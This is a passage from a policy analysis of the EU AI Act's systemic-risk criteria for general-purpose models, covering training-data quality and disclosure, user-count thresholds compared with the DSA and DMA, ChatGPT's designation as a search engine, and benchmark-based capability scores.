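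That rating works well for exam questions, which resemble the pages that score highly. It would be a poor way to judge data for writing dialogue or operating a computer. Human judgement may not be a good substitute, because DataComp-LM (Li et al., 2024) found that people's ratings of individual pages did little to predict which data would train a better model.

### When better data replaced scale

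The best-known early demonstration is phi-1, a small programming model that Microsoft described in *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used GPT-4 to rate the educational value of about 100,000 code samples, then trained a classifier on those ratings and used it to select about 6 billion tokens of code. They added about 1 billion tokens of textbook passages generated by GPT-3.5 and a smaller set of exercises.

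Phi-1 has 1.3 billion parameters and processed about 51 billion tokens, in several passes over the data. StarCoder, an open programming model of the same year, has 15.5 billion parameters and processed 1 trillion:

phi-1: 6 × (1.3 × 10^9) × (51 × 10^9) ≈ 4.0 × 10^20 FLOP

StarCoder: 6 × (15.5 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) ≈ 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP

On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, phi-1 solved 50.6% and StarCoder 33.6%, although StarCoder used over 200 times as much compute. A separate comparison isolated the effect of the data by fixing the model at 350 million parameters. The model scored 12.2% when trained on unfiltered code, 17.7% on filtered code and 20.1% on filtered code with the artificial textbooks added.

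Critics suspected that the exercises resembled the test. The researchers removed over 40% of them, starting with those closest to the test problems, and retrained the model, which still beat StarCoder. More importantly, phi-1 could do little except write short Python programs. Its compute figure also excludes the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were needed to create the data.

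Later work extended the result to general models. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise text resembling good answers to questions, and kept the tenth of their web pages that it ranked highest. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of this data scored 64% on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times the compute. Patel and Han also found a 12-fold gain from better data, measured on small models.

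Phi-4 shows that a model trained largely on synthetic data can reason well about science but recall far fewer facts. Microsoft used GPT-4o to help write much of the training text. Phi-4 then outscored GPT-4o on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 56.1% to 50.6%. But on the factual test SimpleQA, it scored 3.0%, compared with GPT-4o's 39.4%.

A threshold based on the share of synthetic data would not track data quality, because neither a higher nor a lower share is consistently better. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models on different mixtures. Given enough data, a mix of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rewritten text alone was no faster than web text, and models trained only on artificial textbooks did noticeably worse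 on many kinds of text.

These gains can bring a model below the Act's compute threshold without making it less capable. Suppose a developer needs 50 trillion ordinary tokens to bring a model with 100 billion parameters to the capability it wants. Training takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the threshold. If better data lets the developer reach the same capability with a fifth of the tokens, training takes 10 trillion tokens and 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The Commission's two countable measures, data set size and compute, are therefore most likely to miss the models whose data quality it most needs to know.

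It is uncertain how often this happens near the frontier. Most of the experiments used models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, and the largest developers can filter their data too. As with better algorithms, the problem is greatest when some developers gain much more than others.

### What providers disclose

The form for the mandatory public summary of training content comes from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which offers only three size bands for each kind of data:

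| Kind of data | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio or video, each | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

The middle band for text spans a factor of 10,000, so it would include both phi-1's 7 billion tokens and a data set of 9 trillion. Providers give the size after filtering and before training, so repeated passes do not count. They may use a different unit or leave out data sets that keep changing, and they need not name the tokeniser.

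OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the model's data in the highest band for text, images, audio and video. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3-3B Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) puts SmolLM3 in the same text band, though Hugging Face also volunteers the exact figure and the tokeniser. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that a regulator cannot tell 12 trillion tokens from 50 trillion from the band alone.

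The bands can rank two models in the opposite order from their training compute. Maynard's dataset, *EU AI Act*, lists Phi-4 in the middle text band. But Microsoft used about 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train it, four times as much as Hugging Face used to train SmolLM3, which is in the band above.

Reported data sizes can also understate the total for models built on other models. If the original is already on the EU market, the Commission lets the provider of a modified version report only the data used for the modification. NVIDIA places a 12-billion-parameter model that handles text and images in the middle text band and names the earlier model it comes from, whose base NVIDIA had trained on 20 trillion tokens. To find the total, a reader has to trace the summaries back through each earlier model and add up the amounts.

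Providers name the models that generated their synthetic data but need not say how much of it they used. OpenAI lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, along with unnamed specialised models. The Commission also tells providers to report synthetic text from a public data set under public data, and it does not treat data as synthetic if AI was only used to clean or label it. Two companies that relied equally on machine-written text could therefore give quite different answers.

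The vagueness is partly deliberate. Recital 107 says the summary should be comprehensive "instead of technically detailed", mainly so that copyright holders and others can enforce their rights, and the Commission wanted to protect trade secrets. By contrast, Open Future's *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content* (2024) proposed that providers report total tokens and how they produced them. Under the Commission's own draft of January 2025, providers would have reported sizes by data source, according to Jones Day's *European Commission's AI Code Of Practice And Training Data Summary Template* (2025).

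Some providers have not published a summary. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by researchers in Dublin, lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that appear to need one. The researchers also grade the summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out the 242 measures they use, which cover matters such as clarity and completeness. GPT-6 Astra's summary gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The grades rate the summary rather than the data, so a clear description of poor data could still get a high grade.

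The AI Office can obtain much more in confidence. Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires providers to document where their data came from, how they selected and filtered the data, and how many data points they used. Companies that follow the code of practice record this in a standard form. The form, as reproduced by the compliance software company Dastra, requires the number of data points to "at least one significant figure" and a definition of the unit.

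Rounding the amount of training data to one significant figure makes compute estimates imprecise. Llama 3.1 405B's 15.6 trillion tokens would round to 20 trillion, which would raise a compute estimate from 3.8 × 10^25 to 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP. According to the *Model Documentation Form* itself, the AI Office also has to request the information and state its legal basis and purpose. It would therefore need some other reason to look at a model before it learned anything precise about the data.

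### Industry's case for compute

In 2025 the Commission consulted on whether training compute was the best measure of a model's generality and capabilities. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, supports compute over data "for now". It argues that data quality affects performance more than volume does, and that methods for measuring either are less developed than those for compute, which providers must track anyway, for instance to estimate energy use.

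This is a good argument against a token threshold, but it also weakens the case for a compute threshold, which, as Hooker objected, ignores quality too. The submission acknowledges that a compute threshold can overlook large gains made with little compute, and it prefers direct tests of capability in the long run. *Training Compute Thresholds* also finds that other metrics do worse, so it calls compute the best proxy available before deployment.

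The submission's objection to tracking the compute behind synthetic data is less convincing. The objection is that a developer rarely uses a whole synthetic data set and cannot isolate the compute for the part it keeps. The guidelines the Commission adopted do not require the developer to isolate it, because they also count the compute for discarded samples. A synthetic data set that serves several models is a harder case. If generating it took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and the developer uses it for five models, counting the full amount for each model gives a total of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the compute actually used to generate the data.

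### What the data are about

The strongest reason to keep data among the criteria is that the choice of training data can limit a specific dangerous capability without reducing general ability. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they first filtered out documents that could help someone develop biological weapons. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject without worsening their performance on unrelated tasks. The effect also withstood attempts to teach the models the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of further training.

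Each model took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, by the 6ND formula. Parameters, tokens and compute were the same for the filtered and unfiltered versions, and only the content of the data showed which was more dangerous. The filtered models could still use hazardous information when someone supplied it in a prompt, so a clean data set does not prove that a model is safe, particularly if the model can search the web.

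The US has previously based a threshold on the content of training data. The executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models but only 10^23 for those trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as the letters that represent DNA or proteins. The lower threshold was meant for specialised models like ESM3, which was trained on proteins. The word "primarily" left a large gap, because a developer could add 1 trillion tokens of genetic sequences to 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text and still be subject to the higher threshold, with biology making up only 6% of the total.

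Annex XIII already mentions biological sequences, but under criterion (d), as a type of input or output. A model that reads and writes only ordinary English may still have learned from thousands of virology papers, and criterion (d) does not obviously cover such training data. The Commission could use its power under Article 52(4) to specify that the "quality" of a data set in criterion (b) includes its coverage of listed hazardous subjects. It could judge coverage by the absolute amount of such material, which would avoid the gap in the American order, and by whether the provider had filtered it out. A specialised biology model would still be outside the class unless it met the Act's definition of a general-purpose model.

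## Can the number of users serve as a threshold?

Parameters, data and compute describe how a developer built a model. The last two criteria in Annex XIII, (f) on market reach and (g) on registered end-users, concern how widely people use the model.

Companies can count users accurately enough for a threshold, and the EU already uses such thresholds for online platforms. But user numbers suit products better than models, because a popular app may last for years while the company behind it replaces the model every few months. It is also doubtful whether the Commission has the legal power to classify a model as having systemic risk based on its popularity alone.

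### Why popularity could be a risk in itself

The main argument comes from *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another of the six JRC studies. Chatbots influence what information people see and how it is framed. One slanted answer has very little effect, but a widely used model gives similar answers to millions of people, and the small effects can add up to a large effect on society.

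Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot leans slightly to one side when it discusses politics, and that one such conversation in 1,000 changes somebody's opinion. If 10,000 people each have ten political conversations with it a year, it changes 100 opinions a year. If 10 million people do, it changes 100,000, all in the same direction.

Röttger and colleagues also mention gender stereotypes in creative writing, the spread of American cultural norms, and false information about climate change, none of which requires an advanced model. They accept that such harms are probably less severe than those people fear from frontier models, and that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. But they think the harms are almost certainly happening already, through ordinary use rather than deliberate misuse. Their evidence consists of examples, and they do not measure how far a biased model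 shifts its users' views, so it is hard to say whether a model becomes a concern at 1 million users or at 100 million.

Hacker and colleagues add that when hundreds of applications rely on one model, they all inherit its errors. If one company turns a person down because of the model's bias, the next company that uses the model may do the same. They also point out that separate models can fail in the same way if developers trained them on similar data. A count of users per model would miss this. If 50 models shared a bias and each had 1 million users, a threshold of 5 million would cover none of them.

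### How the JRC study would count users

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for example by typing a question or uploading a document. They leave out people who read an article that a model wrote or receive a decision based on its analysis, because including them would make almost every internet user a user of every major model.

Excluding people who are affected by a model but don't use it can understate the model's impact. If 50 bank employees use a model to assess a million loan applications, its reach is counted as 50. A model that runs in a few hospitals or power stations would also have a low count, however much depends on it. The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems cover some of these uses, including lending.

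The basic measure is the number of people who send a model more than N requests within a period T. Röttger and colleagues suggest a month for T, since companies already track monthly use. They do not fix N, but want it above one, to exclude people who try the model only once, and low enough to include casual users.

How a company would count users depends on how they reach the model. On a website or app, it would count registered users. For visitors who do not log in, it would count IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. Counting IP addresses is less accurate because one person may use several.

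Developers can also connect their own software to a model through an application programming interface (API). For this type of access, the model's provider would count customers. Counting requests would be misleading because one customer may send millions. Counting API keys, the codes that give software access, would also be misleading because a customer can create many of them and a key is not tied to a particular model.

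An API customer may be a company whose app serves millions of people. The model's developer sees only one customer and cannot count the app's users. Röttger and colleagues would therefore require every company that makes a model available to users, whether or not it developed the model, to report its number of EU users each month. The authority would then add up the figures for each model.

Small companies would be exempt from reporting. The reporting threshold would depend on how many people use any of a company's general-purpose models. Röttger and colleagues expect it to be in the thousands, so hundreds of companies would have to report. A separate and much higher threshold, probably in the millions, would apply to each model's total number of users. For models above it, the authority would consider the number of users as one factor in deciding whether the model poses systemic risk. Röttger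 and colleagues suggest collecting reports for several months before setting either threshold, because nobody yet knows how many people in the EU use each model.

They leave open whether the AI Act permits such reporting. The Commission can request information from a model's provider, but an app company that uses someone else's model is usually not its provider. A delegated act could not require such a company to report monthly, so a complete reporting system would probably need legislation.

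### A worked example

Suppose N is five requests, T is a month and the trigger is 5 million users. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Who reports | What the company counts | Users in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, for its chat app | Registered users | 3,000,000 |
| Developer, for visitors who do not log in | IP addresses | 400,000 |
| Developer, for its API | Customers | 20,000 |
| Cloud company that also offers the model | Customers | 5,000 |
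| Homework app built on the developer's API | Registered users | 2,500,000 |
| **Total** | | **5,925,000** |

The total includes some people twice. Suppose 600,000 pupils use both the homework app and the developer's own app, 100,000 of the IP addresses belong to registered users, and 3,000 API customers also use the chat app. The homework company is also in the total as one of the 20,000 API customers. Without these duplicates, the model has about 5.2 million users, so the reported total is about 13% too high.

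Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to be negligible. That is true of the homework company, which adds one to a total of millions, but may not be for people who use several popular apps. If the threshold were 5.5 million, the duplicates alone would put the model over it. Removing them would require matching people's identities across companies, which would seriously intrude on their privacy for a small gain in accuracy.

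A missing report would distort the total more. If the homework company failed to report, the total would fall to 3.4 million, about a third below the true figure and well under the trigger. The developer's records would count the company as one customer.

### Why not use downloads or surveys?

Röttger and colleagues reject public data, such as download counts from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, as a measure of user numbers. One download may serve a single researcher or an app with 5 million users. Download counts also do not fall when people stop using a model, do not show how many users are in the EU, and do not exist for closed models. Social media mentions, internet searches and news coverage measure attention rather than use, and a developer can inflate some of these figures.

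Surveys would be much more useful for a rule about products than for the Act, which classifies models. Most people know that they use ChatGPT, but few know which version of which model they are using. The Commission would also have to survey a large sample in every member state, perhaps every month, to notice when a model became popular or fell out of use.

### Can reach alone put a model in the class?

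Whether the Commission could designate a chatbot model with 8 million EU users and ordinary capabilities depends on how one reconciles Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk, with Recital 111.

The definition would rule the chatbot out, because reach can make a risk significant but cannot replace the link to high-impact capabilities.

Recital 111 supports designation because it allows market impact through reach as an alternative to such capabilities. However, in the text published by the European Commission, the same sentence begins with the statement that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", so the recital can be cited for either reading.

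Röttger and colleagues conclude that considering reach appears to fit the law. They quote the definition but do not discuss the word "specific", on which the dispute turns. Hacker and colleagues examine three possible meanings:

- The type of risk must exist only in the most advanced models. Almost nothing would qualify, since older models can also discriminate or help attackers.
- The level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others.
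- The risk must come from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if others have it too. Almost any risk from generating text would then qualify.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition but think the law requires a significantly higher level of risk. By that test, if the best model and a much weaker one both favour male job applicants in 4% of answers, the bias is not a systemic risk. A political slant shared by both models could be a systemic risk if the best model is much more persuasive, because its slant may then change many more votes, and that extra risk is specific to its capabilities.

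If the courts adopt this narrow reading, user numbers will matter mainly for models close to the frontier. The Commission could use them to distinguish between two such models, one with 50,000 users and the other with 30 million. The reading would also limit providers' duties, because the same definition applies to the "systemic risks" that Article 55 requires them to assess and mitigate. A company whose model the Commission had designated for its popularity could argue that it did not have to address ordinary bias.

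On the broad reading, the Commission could designate the chatbot with 8 million users, and its provider would have to reduce the risk of bias, among others. The Commission leans towards this reading, but no court has ruled on the question, so it would be safer for the Commission to rely on user numbers only when there is also evidence of advanced capabilities.

Recital 111 also allows thresholds to reflect "the number of users" a model may affect. The Commission might rely on this to raise the compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP but keep it at 10^25 for models with more than 20 million EU users. This legal argument would be weak because user numbers are poor evidence of capability.

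### The 45 million thresholds

Two other EU laws already use thresholds based on the number of users. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines, and gives the largest of them extra duties. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits the market power of very large digital companies, which it calls gatekeepers.

| | DSA | DMA | Annex XIII of the AI Act |
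|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Online platforms and search engines | Companies with core services such as search engines, app stores or social networks | General-purpose models |
| End-users in the EU | 45 million a month | 45 million a month | No number |
| Business users in the EU | No threshold | 10,000 active in a year | 10,000 registered |
| Period | Six-month average | Each of the last three financial years | Not specified |
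| Role of the number | Basis for designation | Part of a presumption that the company is a gatekeeper | Presumption for one of seven criteria |

The DSA requires platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly EU users at least every six months. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, someone who only comes across a platform's content through a link or a search result does not count as a user.

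The figure of 45 million is about a tenth of the EU's population. The Commission has to adjust it by delegated act if the population changes by at least 5% from its 2020 level, or about 22 million people. The European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) reports that the population had grown by only 2.7 million by October 2025 and finds the threshold adequate. This stability is an advantage over compute, because a threshold of 45 million users can stay the same for decades, while the largest training runs have been growing about fivefold each year.

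A user threshold can also catch newcomers quickly. The clothing retailer Shein opened its European site to other sellers in June 2023, reported 108 million monthly users in February 2024 and was designated two months later.

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) combines user thresholds with financial ones. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets both user thresholds for three years and has at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or €75 billion in market value. The company must notify the Commission within two months and may try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can change the counting method by delegated act, but not the thresholds.

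An annex to the DMA explains how to count users. A company counts each person once a month for each service, however often they use it. It uses login data where available and adds an estimate for people who do not log in, based on data such as IP addresses. It may leave out a month with an unforeseen peak or drop, and must explain where its figures could be too high or too low. If the Commission doubts the figures, the company has to supply data based on another measure. Most of these rules could guide a more specific version of criterion (g) of Annex XIII, which currently refers only to "registered end-users".

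### The 10,000 business users

The AI Act's negotiators appear to have taken the figure of 10,000 business users from the DMA, which lawmakers had adopted 15 months before the political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023. That agreement already included the figure, and Fortune (2023) listed it at the time among the possible grounds for designating a model. The final annex does not include the DMA's figure of 45 million end-users.

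The threshold of 10,000 business users is much easier to meet under the AI Act than under the DMA. The DMA counts only business users that were active within the year, and the company must also have 45 million end-users. Under Annex XIII, a provider only has to make the model available to 10,000 registered businesses, so a firm that opened an account two years ago and never used it could count. The EU has more than 30 million businesses, so 10,000 is about 0.03% of them.

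Counting businesses separately makes some sense. Hacker and colleagues observe that the DSA addresses risks that spread among users, while the AI Act addresses risks that spread from a model into the products built on it. A business that builds a model into its software may pass on the model's faults to thousands of customers. But a model that 10,000 firms use to draft letters would also meet the threshold, while one that 200 firms build into very popular apps would not.

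Cloud platforms make the count less certain. Amazon Bedrock, for example, offers its customers Anthropic's Claude alongside models from other developers. If such a platform has 50,000 registered European firms and 300 of them use a particular model, the model's provider has arguably made it available to all 50,000. That would satisfy the presumption, even though far fewer than 10,000 firms use the model. For an openly published model, the count could instead be too low, because 100,000 firms could run it on their own servers without registering with anyone.

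The presumption does limited harm because it settles only one criterion. Its main weakness is that it is a poor indicator of a model's impact. The Commission could improve it under Article 52(4) by counting firms that used the particular model in the past year instead of registered firms. It could probably also raise the number of firms required.

### What happened with ChatGPT

OpenAI has published DSA user figures for ChatGPT's search function since 2024. The first two figures in the table come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

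| Date of figure | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| April 2026 (publication) | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The latest figure is more than four times the DSA threshold and equivalent to about two-fifths of the EU's population.

By 22 October 2025, it was publicly known that ChatGPT search was far above the threshold of 45 million users (Agence Europe, *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*). The Commission was still assessing the service in April 2026 (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*). It designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (European Commission,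 *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The process will have taken about 15 months from the first figure above the threshold to the compliance deadline.

Deciding whether the DSA covered ChatGPT's type of service was harder for the Commission than counting its users. Before the designation, the legal scholar Joan Barata told Tech Policy Press that ChatGPT did not seem to fit any of the law's main categories. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued in *Between search and platform* that it was a hybrid of a search engine and a platform, and cited an estimate that it searches the web for 46% of queries.

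The Commission classified ChatGPT as "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine", according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. How much of the product the designation covers is less clear. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, says that a request for a list of election candidates should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the Commission could go further, because the chat function could be one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

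They also think that gatekeeper status under the DMA is no longer far-fetched. However, the DMA's presumption could not apply soon, because it requires a service to meet the threshold of 45 million users in three consecutive financial years. ChatGPT search had 41.3 million users in the six months to March 2025, so 2025 is probably the first year in which it could have met the threshold, and the third would be 2027. The Commission can designate a gatekeeper earlier, but only after a market investigation.

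These figures count the users of one function in one product, whichever models run it, and leave out people who only chat, so they don't show how many people use a particular OpenAI model. For Annex XIII, OpenAI would have to count each model's users separately, including those who reach it through other companies' apps.

### Late counts, open models and short-lived versions

A developer learns its user numbers only after release, so a user threshold cannot require safety tests before a new model's launch. This delay matters less for bias than for dangerous capabilities, because the effects of bias that Röttger and colleagues describe build up gradually. Some developers can also forecast their user numbers well. A company about to put a new model into an app with 50 million users knows the model will soon have about that many.

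Users of openly published models are harder to count, but many could still be counted because they use the models through hosting companies, which would report their user numbers. Replicate, for example, hosts Meta's Llama models. Röttger and colleagues leave out individuals who run a model only for themselves, because they do not expect such use to affect totals in the millions. But a phone maker could install a small model on 30 million phones, to run without contacting a server. The company would know how many phones it had sold, but perhaps not how many owners used the model.

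Counting users through hosts also creates a fairness problem. A university that publishes a model cannot control who builds an app on it. If the app became popular and the Commission designated the model, the university could have to meet the extra duties and would lose the documentation exemption available to open-source models. The app company, which earned the money, would not take on those duties merely by using the model.

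A more serious difficulty is that companies replace models quickly. In February 2026, Lorente and Gardhouse gave 5.2 as ChatGPT's latest version. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and then GPT-6 Astra. The Commission designated ChatGPT's search function ten months after the first user figure above the threshold. If it took that long to designate a model, the company might already have replaced it. A company with 12 million users could also stay below a trigger of 5 million by dividing them equally among four models.

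Monthly reports would shorten the delay, and the Commission could group related models. Its 2025 guidelines already treat later versions a provider builds from the same large pre-training run as one model. But a new pre-training run would reset the count to zero, even if the app and its users stayed the same. The DSA avoids this problem because it applies to the service.

### Would the extra duties reduce bias?

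Classification would help with risks from a model's reach only if the resulting duties addressed them. Röttger and colleagues checked this against a draft of the code of practice and found most of the commitments general enough to apply. For example, a provider could test for bias and include the results in the report it has to write on each model. Other commitments would help much less. Protecting a model's parameters from theft makes sense if the model can help build weapons, but it would not reduce a chatbot's bias.

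The final code of July 2025 focuses on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights, when they decide what to assess. Hacker and colleagues doubt that discrimination and false information will get much attention in practice.

A reach criterion would also cover more companies and require the AI Office to develop expertise in social harms as well as the dangers of frontier models. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge both drawbacks but do not weigh them against the benefits. Because the AI Office's evaluation unit is small, work on popular but weaker models could easily take time away from work on the most capable ones.

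The DSA's duties are a better match. Designated services must assess their effects on elections, fundamental rights, minors and users' mental well-being, and undergo independent audits every year. Researchers can also request data, and Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the group AlgorithmWatch is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries divert readers from news sites. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, twice the maximum percentage for providers of general-purpose models.

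The AI Act also overlaps with the DSA. Under Recital 118, a provider whose model is part of a service designated under the DSA should normally count as meeting the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks appear that the DSA does not cover. For a product like ChatGPT, designating the model as a systemic risk because of its reach would therefore add little protection against bias beyond what the DSA already requires.

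A user threshold would add more for popular chatbots outside the DSA's categories. A tutoring or companion app that neither searches the web nor publishes users' content could have 60 million users without counting as a platform or search engine under the DSA. Lawmakers could bring such apps under the DSA. The duties would then apply to the product, whose users companies already count. The Commission has to evaluate the DSA by 17 November 2027 and has said that advances in generative AI may lead it to reconsider whether the current categories are adequate.

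## Could tests of what a model can do replace these proxies?

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models, so the most direct way to look for them is to test a model and compare its results with theirs. Tests also detect much of what the compute threshold misses, because better data, distillation and post-training all affect a model's answers, regardless of how much compute they add.

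Tests could replace training compute as the main evidence about a finished model, but not as an early warning. The Commission would also have to keep replacing the tests, because leading models now master many of them within a year or two.

The Commission can already name tests in a delegated act. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), one of the JRC studies, describes how such tests might work but leaves open whether the method is suitable for legal classification.

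### From test results to a single score

The method comes from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They found that language models' results on different tests rise and fall together, so that three numbers per model capture about 97% of the variation. Hobbhahn and colleagues use only the first of these numbers. The procedure has six steps:

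1. Choose tests that are varied, widely accepted, public and still difficult for leading models. Each should cost no more than about $1,000 to run and take one person at most three days.
2. Run many models on all the tests, from weak to strong, and put the results in a table.
3. Standardise the results. For each test, subtract the average score and divide by the spread of the scores, so that no test dominates merely because its scores vary more.
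4. Calculate the first principal component, which gives each test a weight.
5. Multiply a model's results by the weights and add them up.
6. Compare the total with that of a reference model. A model that reaches the reference score has high-impact capabilities.

A model's test scores can be plotted as a point on a graph with one axis for each test. Models that are good at science questions are usually good at mathematics and programming too, so the points form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest. A model's position along that direction serves as a measure of general ability.

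The proposed set has six tests. Four consist of questions or short problems: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA-diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), the hardest level of MATH (a set of mathematics problems), and HumanEval. In the other two, a model works more independently, repairing real software in SWE-bench Verified and doing machine-learning engineering in MLE-Bench.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tried the method on 33 models in early 2025, using only the first four tests. With results written as fractions, they obtained:

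Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

GPQA has the largest weight only because the models' results on it were closest together. After standardisation, each test has 23% to 26% of the total weight. Subtracting 5.25 gives an average model a score of zero.

For DeepSeek-V3, the calculation is:

(2.60 × 0.763) + (3.27 × 0.551) + (2.30 × 0.662) + (1.98 × 0.884) − 5.25 ≈ 1.81

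The study gives 1.83, because it used unrounded weights. The reference model is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, so DeepSeek-V3 is above the threshold.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o (reference) | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 76.3% | 73.5% | 73.2% |
| GPQA-diamond | 55.1% | 43.9% | 35.9% |
| MATH, level 5 | 66.2% | 47.6% | 45.2% |
| HumanEval | 88.4% | 90.2% | 82.9% |
| **Score** | **1.83** | **0.99** | **0.52** |

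The compute threshold classifies the same two models the other way round, covering Llama 3.1 405B but not DeepSeek-V3. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o itself, reach the reference score. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, is also below 10^25 FLOP.

Hobbhahn and colleagues offer an average of the results as a simpler alternative. On their data, it selects the same nine models as the principal component. GPT-4o averages 63.8%, DeepSeek-V3 71.5% and Llama 3.1 405B 59.3%. An average would be easier for companies to apply and for a court to review, so the Commission should use the principal component only if it has a good reason to.

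### A shortcut for weak models

Under the tiered version of the proposal, most models do not need all six tests. A provider starts with MMLU-Pro and stops if its model scores below 65%. The next tests are GPQA and MATH, with minimum scores of 40% and 45%. Only models that pass these stages take the remaining tests and get an overall score. The percentages are illustrative and would have to rise as models improved.

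In the study's data, MMLU-Pro alone would exclude 19 of the 33 models. Excluding any model that fails either GPQA or MATH would remove three more, including Llama 3.1 405B. That leaves 11 models for full testing, among them all nine that reach the reference score.

### Can one number describe a model's ability?

The evidence for a general ability is fairly good. Epoch AI compared models' rankings on different benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also found strong positive correlations in preliminary results from 39 models and 14 benchmarks.

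Researchers disagree about whether one number is enough to summarise a model's capabilities. In the JRC study's example, the first component explains 69% of the variation and the second 18%. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one large component and a second of borderline significance. Earlier studies found either one component or three. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement mainly to changes in the models tested and to benchmark sets that cover too few kinds of task.

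A single score can obscure a model's exceptional ability in one area. A model that solved every HumanEval problem but scored 60% on MMLU-Pro and 35% on the other two tests would get only 0.24, far below the threshold, even if its programming skills were dangerous.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that the first component mostly reflects a model's size and predicts results on new tests poorly. If that were generally true, the score would mostly be another measure of parameter count. But in the JRC example, Qwen2.5-72B scores 1.11, about twice as much as Llama 3.1 405B, with less than a fifth of the parameters.

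Hobbhahn and colleagues also checked whether the ranking depends on the choice of tests. When they removed MMLU-Pro, the order changed for only about 23 of the 528 possible pairs of models. This is reassuring, but most pairs consist of models that clearly differ in ability, while classification depends on small differences between models near the threshold. Mistral Large, for example, scored 0.94, and four more correct answers on GPQA would have put it above GPT-4o.

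The data also contain obvious errors. According to the table, Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, solved 73.3% of the hardest MATH problems, slightly more than OpenAI's o1-preview. This figure may be an estimate, since the researchers filled in missing values statistically. Because the weights come from the same table, errors in weak models' results can also affect the scores of strong ones. The researchers call the exercise a proof of concept and say a real version would have to be much more rigorous.

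### How quickly tests wear out

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

Most of the JRC study's own tests have aged badly:

- **GPQA-diamond:** Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists a best score of 95.5%. The company, which tests models independently, no longer runs new ones on it.
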